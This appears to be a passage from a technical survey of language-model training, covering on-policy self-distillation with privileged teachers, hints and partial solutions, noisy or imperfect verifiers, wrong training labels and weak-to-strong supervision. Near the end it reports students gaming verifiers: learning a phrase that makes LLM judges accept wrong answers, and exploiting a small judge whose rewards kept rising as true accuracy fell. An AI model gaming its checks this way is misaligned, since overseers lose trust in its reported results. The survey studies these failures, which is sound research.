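The teacher was much worse at finding the student's mistakes than at reaching the right answer despite them. When given the solution and asked whether a partly written answer was correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of those that contained an error. Self-distillation needs the teacher's probabilities to favour good steps over bad ones, but they often did not. Qiu and Agarwal had the student write four continuations from a point just before an error, and used the privileged teacher's scores to choose among them. Compared with choosing by the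 student's own preference, this raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% in the smallest model and made no clear difference in the others.

Qiu and Agarwal also trained repeatedly on small sets of problems that the model had failed in all 16 direct attempts. After 16 passes, the students solved them in 3% to 7% of direct attempts, but in 62% to 78% with thinking mode on. Because the sets were so small, 16 passes amounted to at most about 30 updates, so longer training might have achieved more. They call the main source of the gains "reasoning arbitrage", in which a model in thinking mode improves the same model's direct answers.

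Their audit also contains the best evidence that a solution can help. If teacher and student both use thinking mode, a teacher without the solution is identical to the student and provides no training signal. When the teacher had the solution, ordinary self-distillation left the three Qwen3 models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting scores, but a variant called Purified OPSD left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above those scores. Purified OPSD discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution text alone, and keeps the target close to the model's predictions from the problem.

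In a version of this test on OLMo, a non-Qwen model, the researchers kept the loss function the same and changed only the target. Accuracy was 55.8% before training, 52.4% after training on the ordinary target and 58.5% after training on the purified one. The solution therefore helped once they had filtered its effect on the teacher.

### Models that reason at length

An earlier paper, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, also reported harm from ordinary self-distillation in thinking mode. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models with thinking mode on throughout. The student wrote up to 4,096 tokens in training and up to 38,912 in the tests. The teacher was a copy that saw the complete solution. The table gives average accuracy on the three contests, in per cent.

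| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, later thinking version | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 61.2 | 60.4 |

The largest fall, 6.4 points, is 17% of the original score. *Self-Distillation Zero (2026)*, from an overlapping group of researchers, reports that a related method lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 8 to 11 points. In both papers, accuracy held up much better when the student trained with thinking mode off, even though it was on during the tests. The effect also depends on the task. When Kaur and colleagues trained on a number puzzle instead, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in one thinking model and rose by 1.6 in another.

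One of their controls separates the effect of a more capable teacher from the effect of extra information. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student with the 8-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The student's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the problem, but fell from 37.2% to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution.

The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, training on full solutions lowered both the accuracy of a single attempt and the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeded. The second measure matters because it falls when a model stops trying different approaches. A teacher given only the final answer did less harm than one given the whole solution.

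### Why knowing the answer might discourage checking

Kaur and colleagues propose that a teacher that already knows the answer does not need to search for it. For example, a model whose first approach works 60% of the time might reach 80% by checking its work and correcting half of its failures. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher succeeds without checking. A student that copies the teacher's confidence would also stop checking, but without the solution in its prompt, its success rate would drop to 60%. This is the imitation gap described in the theory section.

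Several measurements fit this account. Given the solution, the teacher wrote much shorter answers and stayed accurate. The students' answers also became shorter, by about 20% at the longest limit, but did not stay accurate. In one response that eventually reached the right answer, the student wrote "but" as it began to reconsider. The privileged teacher gave that word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student had.

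Kaur and colleagues also counted "forks", positions where the teacher gives no token a probability above 25%. Showing the teacher the solution reduced the typical share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5% of positions in thinking-mode responses, but the share stayed near 6% in responses from a model that does not use thinking mode. After training, the students used fewer words of doubt and correction, even allowing for their shorter answers. Words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, while words for backtracking fell only slightly, from 6.45 to 6.29, as did hedges such as "maybe", from 3.79 to 3.62. The larger teacher had a stronger effect. Use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 per 1,000 tokens when that teacher saw the solution, but only to 3.79 when it did not.

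Kaur and colleagues say that these findings do not establish the cause, and experiments by Zhang and colleagues give reasons for doubt. Zhang and colleagues found that privileged teachers discouraged words such as "wait" and "check" in both direct answers and long reasoning, but only training on long reasoning made the students worse. When they removed or reduced the loss at these words in training on direct answers, the students' use of the words changed by about 1% at most, and accuracy did not improve. They did not try this on long reasoning, where the harm occurs. The words may also be only a visible sign of the problem, since a model can change its approach without using them.

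In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to reconsidering, and pushed the teacher's activations that way while it scored the student's work. Students then reconsidered about as often as the untrained model did, and their contest accuracy was higher than after ordinary self-distillation. This supports the account, but they also steered the teacher away from a different fault at the same time, so either change could have caused the gain.

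### Students that cite a solution they cannot see

That other fault is a form of leakage. After training, some students justify a step by citing "the reference solution", although their prompt contains none. They learned the phrase from the teacher, which did have a reference solution to cite. Chen and colleagues steered the teacher away from mentioning the reference, which returned the rate of these false citations to that of the untrained model.

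The usual prompt, reproduced in *DAPD* (2026), tells the teacher not to copy or paraphrase the solution and encourages it to backtrack. These instructions may not be enough, because the teacher only scores the student's words, and the solution affects those scores whether or not the teacher would copy it.

A false citation is easy to spot, but leakage is harder to detect when the student states a result it has not yet justified. In the Qiu and Agarwal audit, judges examined the teacher's successful answers to hard problems that it could solve only when given the solution. They found that a third of these answers closely reproduced the supplied text and fewer than half stood on their own as derivations.

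### Answers, hints and strategies

If a full solution tells the teacher too much, a shorter hint might work better. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of help. Three were short hints that a large language model wrote from the solution, under instructions not to give the answer. A strategy names a method or theorem, a framing describes the problem without choosing a method, and a category says only what sort of problem it is. Their average lengths ranged from 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the solution. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the three contests, using the best checkpoint for each.

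| What the teacher sees | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

Short hints did slightly better than full solutions in the two larger models and slightly worse in the smallest. The framing and the category also kept a small advantage in the larger models when results were averaged over three training runs. The differences are too small and inconsistent to favour any one strategy, framing or category.

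The most informative result came from telling the teacher the problem's category. This added almost nothing the teacher could not infer from the problem, yet its students did about as well as any others. Tian and colleagues used a thinking teacher and students that answered directly, so most of the improvement over the untrained model probably came from thinking mode, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. The full solution changed the teacher's probabilities more than any other kind of help at every model size. Since students taught with the category did about as well, a large change in the teacher's probabilities is a poor guide to what the student will learn.

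### Partial solutions

Zhang, the author of *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, tried to keep the benefit of a full solution while limiting how far ahead the teacher can see. His or her method, AR-OPD, uses two teachers with the same parameters. One sees the first half of the solution, and the other sees all of it. The target $q_\lambda$ starts from the first teacher's probabilities and moves part of the way to the second's:

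$$\log q_\lambda=\log q_{\text{half}}+\lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}}-\log q_{\text{half}})-C,$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the teacher with half of the solution considers them equally likely. The teacher with the full solution gives the first token 0.9. With $\lambda=0.6$, the odds in favour of that token are $9^{0.6}\approx3.7$ to 1, so its target probability is 0.79. Setting $\lambda=0$ uses only the half solution and $\lambda=1$ only the full one.

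The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and covered mathematics, code, science and medicine. On average, AR-OPD scored 2.3 points higher than self-distillation with the full solution and 12.1 points higher than the untrained model. It reduced premature conclusions and similar shortcuts by 21.7%.

A separate measurement gives a reason to distrust long solutions. The teacher given the full solution got at least one of four attempts right on 90% of problems whose solutions were under 128 tokens, but on only 9% of those whose solutions were 768 to 1,024 tokens. The problems with longer solutions are presumably harder, and the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have cut off some of the teacher's attempts. On the problems with the longest solutions, this teacher did worse than the one given half the solution.

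### Critiques aimed at the student's mistake

A critique of the student's own attempt should suit that attempt better than a finished solution would. Hübotter and colleagues' error messages are feedback of this kind, and Qiu and Agarwal tested a more precise version in a small pilot. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked the mistake in a wrong answer and wrote an instruction for fixing it. The teacher used this instruction and the solution to write a corrected continuation. Qiu and Agarwal kept the continuations that passed a verifier and made sense without the solution, and trained the student to imitate them.

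The students became better at predicting the corrections, but not at making them. All the versions that included corrections recovered from errors less often than ordinary self-distillation did. When corrections replaced all the ordinary training, contest accuracy fell 7.3 points below the untrained model's for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points below it for the 8-billion-parameter one.

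The recovery test had only 20 to 25 problems, and the untrained models already solved about nine in ten, so there was little room to improve. The students also imitated text the teacher had written, whereas Hübotter and colleagues' students got feedback on their own text. The pilot is therefore evidence against copying corrections, but it did not test showing critiques to a teacher that scores the student's attempts.

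### A more capable teacher with extra information

In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that was larger than its student and also had privileged information. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught a 1.7-billion-parameter one, with step-by-step hints that left out the final answer. When only the teacher saw the hints, the student improved a little faster at first, but then its performance declined and its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, collapsed. Giving the hints to both models during training avoided the decline, but the student gained less than it did without hints.

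Yu and colleagues attribute this to "privilege illusion": part of the teacher's lead comes from ability the student could acquire, and part from hints it will never have. To separate them, DOPD shows the hints to a copy of the student and compares it with the teacher:

$$A=\left|\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher with hints}}}{p_{\text{student with hints}}}\right|.$$

Suppose the teacher with hints gives a token a probability of 0.8, and the student without hints gives it 0.2. If the student would give it 0.75 with the hints, then $A$ is only 0.06, and nearly all the difference comes from the information in the hints. If the hints would only raise the student to 0.3, then $A$ is 0.98, and the difference comes mainly from capability. DOPD trains the student strongly on tokens where $A$ is large and the teacher is more confident than the student. On other tokens it trains the student more weakly, sometimes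 towards the predictions of the student's own copy with hints.

To check whether $A$ identifies the important tokens, Yu and colleagues left some tokens out of ordinary distillation. Dropping the 20% of tokens with the highest $A$ roughly halved the gain at step 100, while dropping a random 20% made almost no difference.

The student's average score over eight benchmarks was 39.1 before training, 43.9 after ordinary distillation and 51.4 after DOPD. The teacher averaged 52.8 without hints. DOPD's 7.5-point lead over ordinary distillation does not show how much the hints contributed, because DOPD also changes the loss and the weight of each token. Even where $A$ is large, the target still comes from a teacher that sees the hints, so it can reflect information that the student lacks. GPT-5.4, another company's model, wrote the hints, so the student also benefited indirectly from a third model.

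### Where the results conflict

Shrestha and Tessier's results differ most sharply from Qiu and Agarwal's on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both pairs used a thinking teacher and a student that answered directly in training and in the tests. Giving the teacher the solution raised the student's contest score by 12 points in Shrestha and Tessier's paper and lowered it by 15 in Qiu and Agarwal's. The training problems were different, and so were some of the contests. Shrestha and Tessier also chose each student's best checkpoint using two of their tests, whereas Qiu and Agarwal reported every student at step 100. If the solution helps early and does harm later, as the audit found, choosing the best checkpoint would favour it. Chance may also account for part of the difference, because Shrestha and Tessier trained each student only once. Training on both sets of problems with the same code,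 and reporting every checkpoint over several runs, would show which of these explanations matters.

The results on hints conflict as well. Shrestha and Tessier found that a student scored 31% on AIME 2024 when its teacher saw an abstract hint, compared with 61% when the teacher saw a full solution. Tian and colleagues' strategies are similar hints, but they never lowered scores by more than about 3 points on average. The difference may arise because Shrestha and Tessier turned off the teacher's thinking mode for this comparison and used the tiny cap that can push a student away from its teacher. The same two choices may explain why showing the teacher another problem's solution helped their students, while a similar substitution lowered scores by 2 points for Zhang and colleagues' students.

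Researchers agree that self-distillation in thinking mode often does harm, but they have not isolated the reason. When Zhang and colleagues turned on thinking mode for the student's training answers, the answers also became much longer and the loss covered only their first 1,024 tokens, so the student may have suffered because it never practised the end of a long argument. Two results suggest that the teacher's access to the solution is at least part of the cause. Extending the loss to the first 4,096 tokens gave no clear improvement, and a larger teacher without the solution helped Kaur and colleagues' student despite the same short training answers. Kaur and colleagues lacked the resources to train on answers as long as those in their tests, so full-length practice might still prevent some of the harm.

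## Language models: training when answers or teachers are unverified

The experiments in the last two sections used problems with known answers, and the teacher usually read a correct solution. Many training sets are less reliable. A reference solution may contain a mistake, and a teacher without a solution may misunderstand the problem. Distillation trains the student to copy such mistakes as strongly as correct guidance, because its loss only measures how far the student is from the teacher.

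In the earlier problem, the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$ is 14. Suppose that, when it reaches the answer, the student assigns a probability of 0.6 to 14 and 0.2 to 12, while a teacher given a faulty solution assigns them 0.01 and 0.98. In the single-token version of on-policy distillation, the reward is $\log(0.01/0.6)\approx-4.1$ for writing 14 and $\log(0.98/0.2)\approx1.6$ for writing 12. If the teacher had instead assigned 0.98 to 14, the reward for writing it would have been only about 0.5. The faulty teacher also scores every token before the answer, so it may discourage correct steps too.

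### Unchecked, failed and misjudged answers

Papers use words such as "unverified" and "noisy" for situations that need different remedies. An unchecked answer, such as a worked solution copied from a public collection, may well be right. The obvious remedy is to check it or give it less weight.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) uses "unverified" for responses that were checked and failed, although most of them are not wrong answers. Of the responses that a 1.7-billion-parameter student wrote during self-distillation, 28% reached the correct answer and 62% hit the 1,024-token limit before giving any answer, which leaves about 10% that finished with a wrong one.

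A misjudged answer is one on which the verifier errs, either by rejecting a correct answer (a false negative) or by accepting a wrong one (a false positive). Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a false negative in which a checker that compares text rejects $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac16$ because the reference answer is written as $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, which is the same number. Checking more answers with the same verifier does not remove either kind of error.

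### Testing the teacher on each problem

One safeguard against a wrong teacher is to test it before using its advice. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Distill*, do this separately for every prompt. Their teachers have no privileged information. Each one is a copy of the student's base model that has already had reinforcement learning in mathematics, code or instruction following, so its advantage is greater capability. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

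1. The student writes four responses.
2. Meanwhile, the teacher writes three responses of its own, and a verifier checks them.
3. If at least two of the teacher's responses pass, the student learns by the single-token version of on-policy distillation.
4. Otherwise, the algorithm ignores the teacher and uses reinforcement learning. Each student response earns its verifier reward minus the group's average.

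For example, if one of the student's four responses is correct, step 4 assigns 0.75 to every token in that response and −0.25 to every token in the other three.

With three attempts, the test is rough. A teacher that solves a problem 80% of the time passes the test 90% of the time, but one that solves it 40% of the time still passes 35% of the time. Stricter tests are not necessarily better. In a trial with five attempts, students did best when the teacher had to succeed on three. Requiring all five discarded so much good guidance that the student's score on one contest fell to 52.0%, below the 54.3% it reached with no test.

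The teacher's confidence was nearly useless as a guide for code, though it would be easier to obtain. In comparisons between a coding prompt that the teacher solved at least 70% of the time and one that it solved less often, its confidence was higher on the first only 51% of the time. In mathematics, the figure was 73%.

The next table gives average scores on seven benchmarks. TrOPD is an earlier method that decides token by token how far to trust the teacher, based on how well the two models agree.

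| Training | 4 billion parameters | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| TrOPD | 56.5 | 62.7 |
| Teacher-gated distillation | 56.7 | 63.5 |
| The teachers themselves | 57.6 | 64.9 |

The gains over ordinary distillation are modest, and the smaller model's lead over TrOPD is too small to be meaningful. Part of the gain comes from reinforcement learning on the prompts where the teacher failed. In mathematics, the smaller student averaged 62.2% with ordinary distillation, 63.5% when it skipped those prompts, and 64.7% when it used reinforcement learning on them. But when one small student learned all three subjects together, skipping the prompts worked slightly better than reinforcement learning. In one matched comparison, the tests made each training step only 5.9% longer, because the teacher's processors otherwise sit idle while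 the student writes.

The method tests whether the teacher can solve the problem, but the student learns from the teacher's comments on an attempt the teacher didn't write. Qiu and Agarwal found that a teacher can be good at reaching the answer but poor at spotting where a student went wrong. The test also wouldn't work for a privileged teacher with the answer in its prompt, because that teacher could pass by copying. If the reference answer were wrong and the verifier used the same reference, a teacher that copied it would still pass.

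### Training only on responses that passed

Hossain and colleagues check the student's responses instead of the teacher's. To find where a privileged teacher has the greatest advantage, they first cut off the student's responses at various points and had the untrained model finish them, with or without the reference solution in its prompt. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

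| Original response | Model | Without the solution | With the solution | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.7 billion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Failed | 1.7 billion | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Correct | 4 billion | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Failed | 4 billion | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Ordinary self-distillation trains on every response, so with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 72% of its updates were on failed ones. OASIS, the method Hossain and colleagues propose, drops the failed responses, although the teacher could offer much more help on them.

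Their reason is the imitation gap. On a failed response, the teacher does better because it was given the solution. Giving it only the final answer produced 0.23 of the 0.40 advantage, and having the answer is not a skill the student can copy. The student learns only the average of the teacher's advice, which may be vague where that advice depends on the solution. On a correct response, the student can already succeed from its current position without help, so it is more likely to be able to follow the teacher's advice. Responses that ran out of space also contain no example of how to finish.

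OASIS changes what goes into self-distillation but keeps the loss function:

1. The student writes eight responses to a problem, and a verifier compares their final answers with the known one.
2. If none is correct, the problem is skipped, apart from a rare exception when a whole small batch has no correct response.
3. Otherwise, the student trains on its shortest correct response.
4. In place of the reference solution, the teacher's prompt contains another of the student's responses to the same problem, usually a failed one.

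The last step makes sense because, on correct responses, the teacher's predictions hardly depended on what else was in its prompt. Most of the remaining difference between teacher and student came from thinking mode, as in the previous section. OASIS therefore needs a final answer for each problem but no worked solution.

Average accuracy on the three mathematics contests was as follows, in per cent.

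| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 59.9 | 62.6 |
| GRPO | 37.7 | 60.5 | 62.9 |
| Self-distillation | 40.2 | 61.8 | 62.8 |
| OASIS | 40.7 | 63.7 | 65.8 |

OASIS's advantage over self-distillation is smaller than it appears in the table. When Hossain and colleagues gave ordinary self-distillation more problems and more training steps, it reached 63.6% at 4 billion parameters and 64.8% at 8 billion. OASIS also had to generate about sixteen times as much text for the smallest model, and most of its scores come from a single training run.

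It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from dropping failed responses. On AIME 2024, the smallest model scored 54.2% when it trained on its shortest correct responses and 52.3% on its longest. Ordinary self-distillation, which includes failed responses, scored 53.9%. These differences could be chance, since the contest has only thirty questions, but they suggest that brevity matters about as much as correctness.

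The theory is also inconclusive. A reference solution follows from its problem, so a more capable student might work out what the teacher read. An advantage of 0.40 therefore includes both help the student could never use and help it could learn from. The proof about average advice also assumes an uncapped loss, but the cap used here reduced the sum of the positive terms in the divergence by 97% on correct responses.

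### Agreement in place of a known answer

Both methods need a verifier. *Verify Before You Distill* cites GATES (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) as an alternative for when there is none. In GATES, the teacher reads a source document that the student will not have and answers the same question several times. If its answers agree, the method treats them as reliable and trains the student on them.

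Agreement among a teacher's answers is good evidence if the teacher is usually right and its mistakes are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the teacher is right 70% of the time. A majority of five answers is then right 84% of the time. If the teacher is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting is less accurate than taking a single answer. Voting is safer on questions with many possible answers, because independent mistakes rarely produce the same wrong answer.

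But repeated answers from one model reading one document are not independent. If the document gives an outdated dosage, or the model reads an ambiguous question the same way each time, all five answers may agree and be wrong. Asking more times would only increase confidence in the mistake. A different document or an outside check could reveal it.

### Correcting for a faulty verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, so its false-positive rate $\rho_0$ is 0.1 and its false-negative rate $\rho_1$ is 0.2. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections that use these rates. Let $\tilde r$ be 1 if the verifier accepts a response and 0 otherwise.

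The backward correction estimates the reward that a perfect verifier would have given:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

An accepted response gets a reward of $0.9/0.7\approx1.29$ and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.7\approx-0.14$. A correct response is accepted 80% of the time, so its reward averages $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$. A wrong response is accepted 10% of the time, so its reward averages $0.1\times1.29-0.9\times0.14=0$. If the two error rates add to nearly 1, the denominator is tiny and the corrected rewards become very noisy.

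The forward correction avoids the division and needs only $\rho_1$. It weights accepted responses by $\rho_1=0.2$ and rejected ones by $\rho_1-1=-0.8$. The table compares the averages.

| Reward | Accepted | Rejected | Average if correct | Average if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

If the verifier's errors are random, training on uncorrected rewards moves the model in the right direction on average, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. Cai and colleagues argue that uncorrected rewards bias the training, but adding a constant to every reward does not change the average update, which depends on the difference in reward between correct and wrong responses. That difference is 0.7 without a correction, 0.7 with the forward correction and 1 with the backward one.

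Standard GRPO cancels the corrections because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread. A group with two accepted and two rejected responses therefore gets scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1 whichever row of the table supplies the rewards. Cai and colleagues recognise this and omit this normalisation, so when the verifier rejects a whole group, their forward correction makes every response in it less likely, whereas standard GRPO would learn nothing from that group. Some of the reported gains may come from this difference rather than from knowing the noise rates.

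To test the forward correction on real errors, they used a rule-based checker that rejects many correct answers. They estimated $\rho_1$ during training by rechecking a random sample of rejected responses with a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 600 responses and rejects 400, and the language model marks 38 of 100 sampled rejections as correct. Applying that 38% to all 400 rejections, as with the audited answers in the section on statistical corrections, gives an estimated 152 wrongly rejected responses. If everything the checker accepted was correct, the false-negative rate is $152/752$, or about 20%.

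The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
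| Checker, appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker. Overturning rejections without the correction made three of the four models worse, perhaps because the appeals model accepted wrong answers.

Cai and colleagues also simulated a verifier whose errors depended on formatting. It accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in risky ones, such as those without a box around the final answer. Uncorrected training lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. These gains are surprising because the corrections were designed for constant error rates. In another test, the forward correction worked about equally well with estimates of $\rho_1$ from 0.1 to 0.3 when the true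 value was 0.2. Running the same update with an arbitrary constant in place of $\rho_1$ would show whether the estimate matters.

### How much random noise training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues trained models on noisy rewards without correcting for the noise. Their main experiments used 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. Running the tests gave an accurate reward, and they then added errors to it. In the main version, each time a prompt came up, there was a probability $p$ that they inverted every test result for every response to it.

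On 90 held-out problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 89.0 out of 100 late in training with accurate rewards. With up to 20% noise in the rewards, its score stayed within 1 point of that. It scored 1.4 points lower at 25% noise and 2.0 points lower at 30%. At 40%, the share of problems it solved in one attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% with accurate rewards. The differences are uncertain, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points lower to 1.8 points higher.

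Training tolerates this noise because the average update still points in the right direction as long as fewer than half the groups have inverted rewards. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses every response's score relative to the others, which makes the update exactly backwards. If this happens with probability $p$, the average update is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. At 20% noise, it is 60% of the correct update, and at 50% it is zero.

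Errors that affect responses differently are more harmful, because they change which response looks best. The table gives final scores out of 100 with 10% noise.

| What each error inverts | Qwen3, 8 billion | GLM4, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results for a prompt | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test, for all responses | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All tests, for one response | 86.3 | 83.5 |
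| One test, for one response | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Many of these figures come from only one or two training runs. The finding that 20% noise does little harm applies to the version of noise in the second row, which was among the mildest. A real verifier is more likely to misjudge one response than to reverse its verdicts on a whole group.

### Why systematic errors are worse

Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise does not model a verifier's systematic errors. Random errors partly cancel when the student returns to a problem, but systematic errors recur. If the reference answer is wrong for 5% of problems, the average error rate is low, but on those problems the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts those that match the wrong reference. Training then reinforces the wrong answer whenever the student gives it.

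A student can also make a verifier's errors more common by learning to write answers that trigger them. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. If 5% of the student's wrong answers begin this way, the phrase adds at most 2 to 3 percentage points to the false-positive rate. But training rewards the phrase, and once every response includes it, the judge might accept half of all wrong answers. An error rate measured before training would not reflect this increase.

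Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the Python tests with a language model that predicted their results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student's best score was 87.1, close to the 90.0 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, so the smaller one's weakness was accepting too many wrong ones. The researchers did only one training run with each judge, and they do not claim to have shown how the student exploited the smaller one.

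The mild losses in their main test therefore do not conflict with the harm Cai and colleagues found. The format-dependent errors were more frequent and systematic, because a given response to a given problem always received the same verdict. Other researchers disagree more directly about noise. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Zhu and Kang found that noise does hurt performance, rebutting work in which Qwen models learned from incorrect rewards.

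### Wrong answers in the training set

A wrong reference answer affects reinforcement learning only if the student sometimes gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a label active. If the student never gives the wrong answer, the label is inactive. Every response then earns zero reward, so the student learns nothing from the problem.

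In one study, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model was trained on 800 mathematics problems, with some of the answers replaced by text the model would almost never write. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% with 10% wrong labels, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%. These inactive labels remove problems from training without teaching anything false, so the 8.4-point drop between 10% and 50% wrong labels is mostly due to lost data.

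Their remedy, online label refinement, replaces suspicious labels with the student's own answers. After an initial period, it changes a label to the student's most common answer if that answer was also the most common in most earlier passes and the share of responses giving each pass's most common answer has been rising. For example, suppose a problem's correct answer is 14 but its label is 12. If 14 is the student's most common answer in three successive passes, with 3, 4 and then 6 of its 8 responses, the method changes the label to 14.

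With refinement, accuracy was 44.9%, 44.4% and 44.9% at the same three noise rates, so refinement recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to inactive labels. Yang and colleagues also simulated active labels, using wrong answers that the model produced during training. Across noise rates from 10% to 90%, refinement raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones.

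The idea works because training on correctly labelled problems also improves the student on the others. Early in training, its accuracy rose at a similar rate on problems with right and wrong labels. The supporting proof assumes that the student initially assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong label. If the student consistently gives the same wrong answer to a problem, refinement could replace a correct label with that answer. GATES has the same weakness, except that it relies on agreement among the teacher's answers rather than the student's.

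### Self-training with a verifier

A model can also improve without any teacher by learning from those of its own responses that a verifier accepts. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several responses to each problem and trains to imitate the accepted ones. STaR, an earlier method for reasoning, repeats this process with the improved model. OASIS is closely related, but its student learns from the teacher copy's probabilities on an accepted response instead of imitating the response. In all of these methods, the verifier supplies the information about which answers are correct, so checking an answer has to be easier than finding one.

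False positives are a serious concern, especially on hard problems. Take the verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and 80% of correct ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, 40% of its responses are correct and accepted, and 5% are wrong and accepted, so about 89% of the responses it learns from are correct. If it solves a problem only 5% of the time, these shares are 4% and 9.5%, so about 70% of the responses it learns from are wrong. If it cannot solve a problem at all and writes eight responses, the verifier has a 57% chance of accepting at least one.

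A second verifier with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. On the problem that the model solves 5% of the time, requiring both verifiers to accept would raise the share of accepted responses that are correct from 30% to 77%. The second verifier would not remove wrong answers that both accept.

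## Experiments in which the supervisor is weaker than the student

Most of the methods described so far depend on something better than the student, such as a larger teacher, a worked solution in the teacher's prompt or a reliable verifier. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI instead had a small model label the training data for a larger one. They wanted a way to study, before the problem arises, how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves.

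Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the design, which many later papers copied:

1. Researchers fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labels new examples, and the researchers fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could have done.

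The usual measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{large model with true labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

In one of Lang and colleagues' tests, on science questions, the supervisor reached 83.8% accuracy, the student 88.1%, and the large model trained on true labels 93.4%. The student therefore recovered $4.3/9.6$, or 45%, of the gap between the supervisor and the large model trained on true labels.

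Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels, but results were poor for reward models.

A student can do better than its labels because it has already learned much of the task in pretraining, and the labels mainly specify which task to do. It is more likely to copy systematic errors in the labels than random ones, much as a verifier's systematic errors do more harm than its random ones.

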